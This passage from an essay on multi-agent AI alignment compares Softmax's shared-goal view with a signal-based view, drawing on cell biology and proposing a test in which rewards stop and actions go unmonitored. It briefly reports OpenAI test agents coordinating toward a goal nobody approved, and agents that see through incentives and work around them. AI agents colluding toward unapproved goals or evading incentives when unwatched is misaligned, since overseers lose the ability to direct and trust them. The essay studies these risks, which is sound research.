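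In July 2026, large numbers of agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated towards a goal that nobody had approved, so capable agents can also hold together as a group without serving the people responsible for them.

Shared goals did not protect the Claude teams. The members ran on the same model and worked on the same assignment, and single copies of the model usually noticed the ethical problem. The teams lacked a way to make one member's warning change what the others did. Softmax could answer that the agents shared only an assignment, not a fundamental goal, but it would then need a way to recognise a fundamental goal before seeing how the group behaves.

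Training one agent well may help the rest of its group. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues train a single "seed" agent to cooperate and study how its behaviour spreads to untrained agents, in a game with open discussion and in a simulated world where agents compete for resources. Spreading cooperation this way is closer to what Softmax wants than imposing a rule from above. But it depends on the untrained agents being easy to influence, which would help an uncooperative seed spread its behaviour just as much.

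### Two theories from the same cells

Softmax thinks all alignment consists of sharing fundamental goals, so it wants to raise agents together until they care about the same things. Lyons and colleagues think matching values is irrelevant and rely on signals such as prices instead.

Both sides cite the cells of a body, and Levin has ties to both. He co-wrote the papers by Lyons and colleagues, and Softmax has listed him as a collaborator. The two sides agree about what liver cells and muscle cells do, but disagree about whether the cells do it because they share a goal or because they respond to signals. Cells doing their normal work in a healthy body would look the same either way, so the success of bodies can't be evidence for one theory over the other.

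Separating cells from the body is more informative. When researchers take liver cells out of an animal and grow them in a flat dish, the cells lose many of their liver functions within days. If they had a goal of helping the organism flourish, we would expect them to try to keep doing liver work, or at least to show some sign that they were failing at it. Instead, their behaviour changes with their surroundings, as Lyons and colleagues would predict. A defender of Softmax could say that the cells lose the shared goal when they lose contact with the body. But if the goal comes and goes with the body's signals, it adds nothing to what the signals already explain.

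This favours the signal-based account of cells, but signals may not be enough for AI agents, which can plan ahead, see through an incentive scheme and look for ways around it. Agents that care about the people they affect would be safer when a signal fails, but nobody knows how to produce them reliably. Some people do care in this way, such as a nurse who still looks after a patient when the supervisor has gone home, and they are better evidence for Softmax's view than liver cells are.

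Researchers could test the difference between the two theories in simulated worlds like Softmax's. They could train one group of agents to value their partners' scores and reward another group for each act of help, until both helped equally often. They could then stop rewarding help without warning and leave some of the agents' actions unmonitored. If both groups stopped helping, the training would have taught the first group only to respond to rewards. If the first group continued, its members would have something like a shared goal. Repeating the test with more capable versions of the agents would show whether that goal becomes more stable as they improve.
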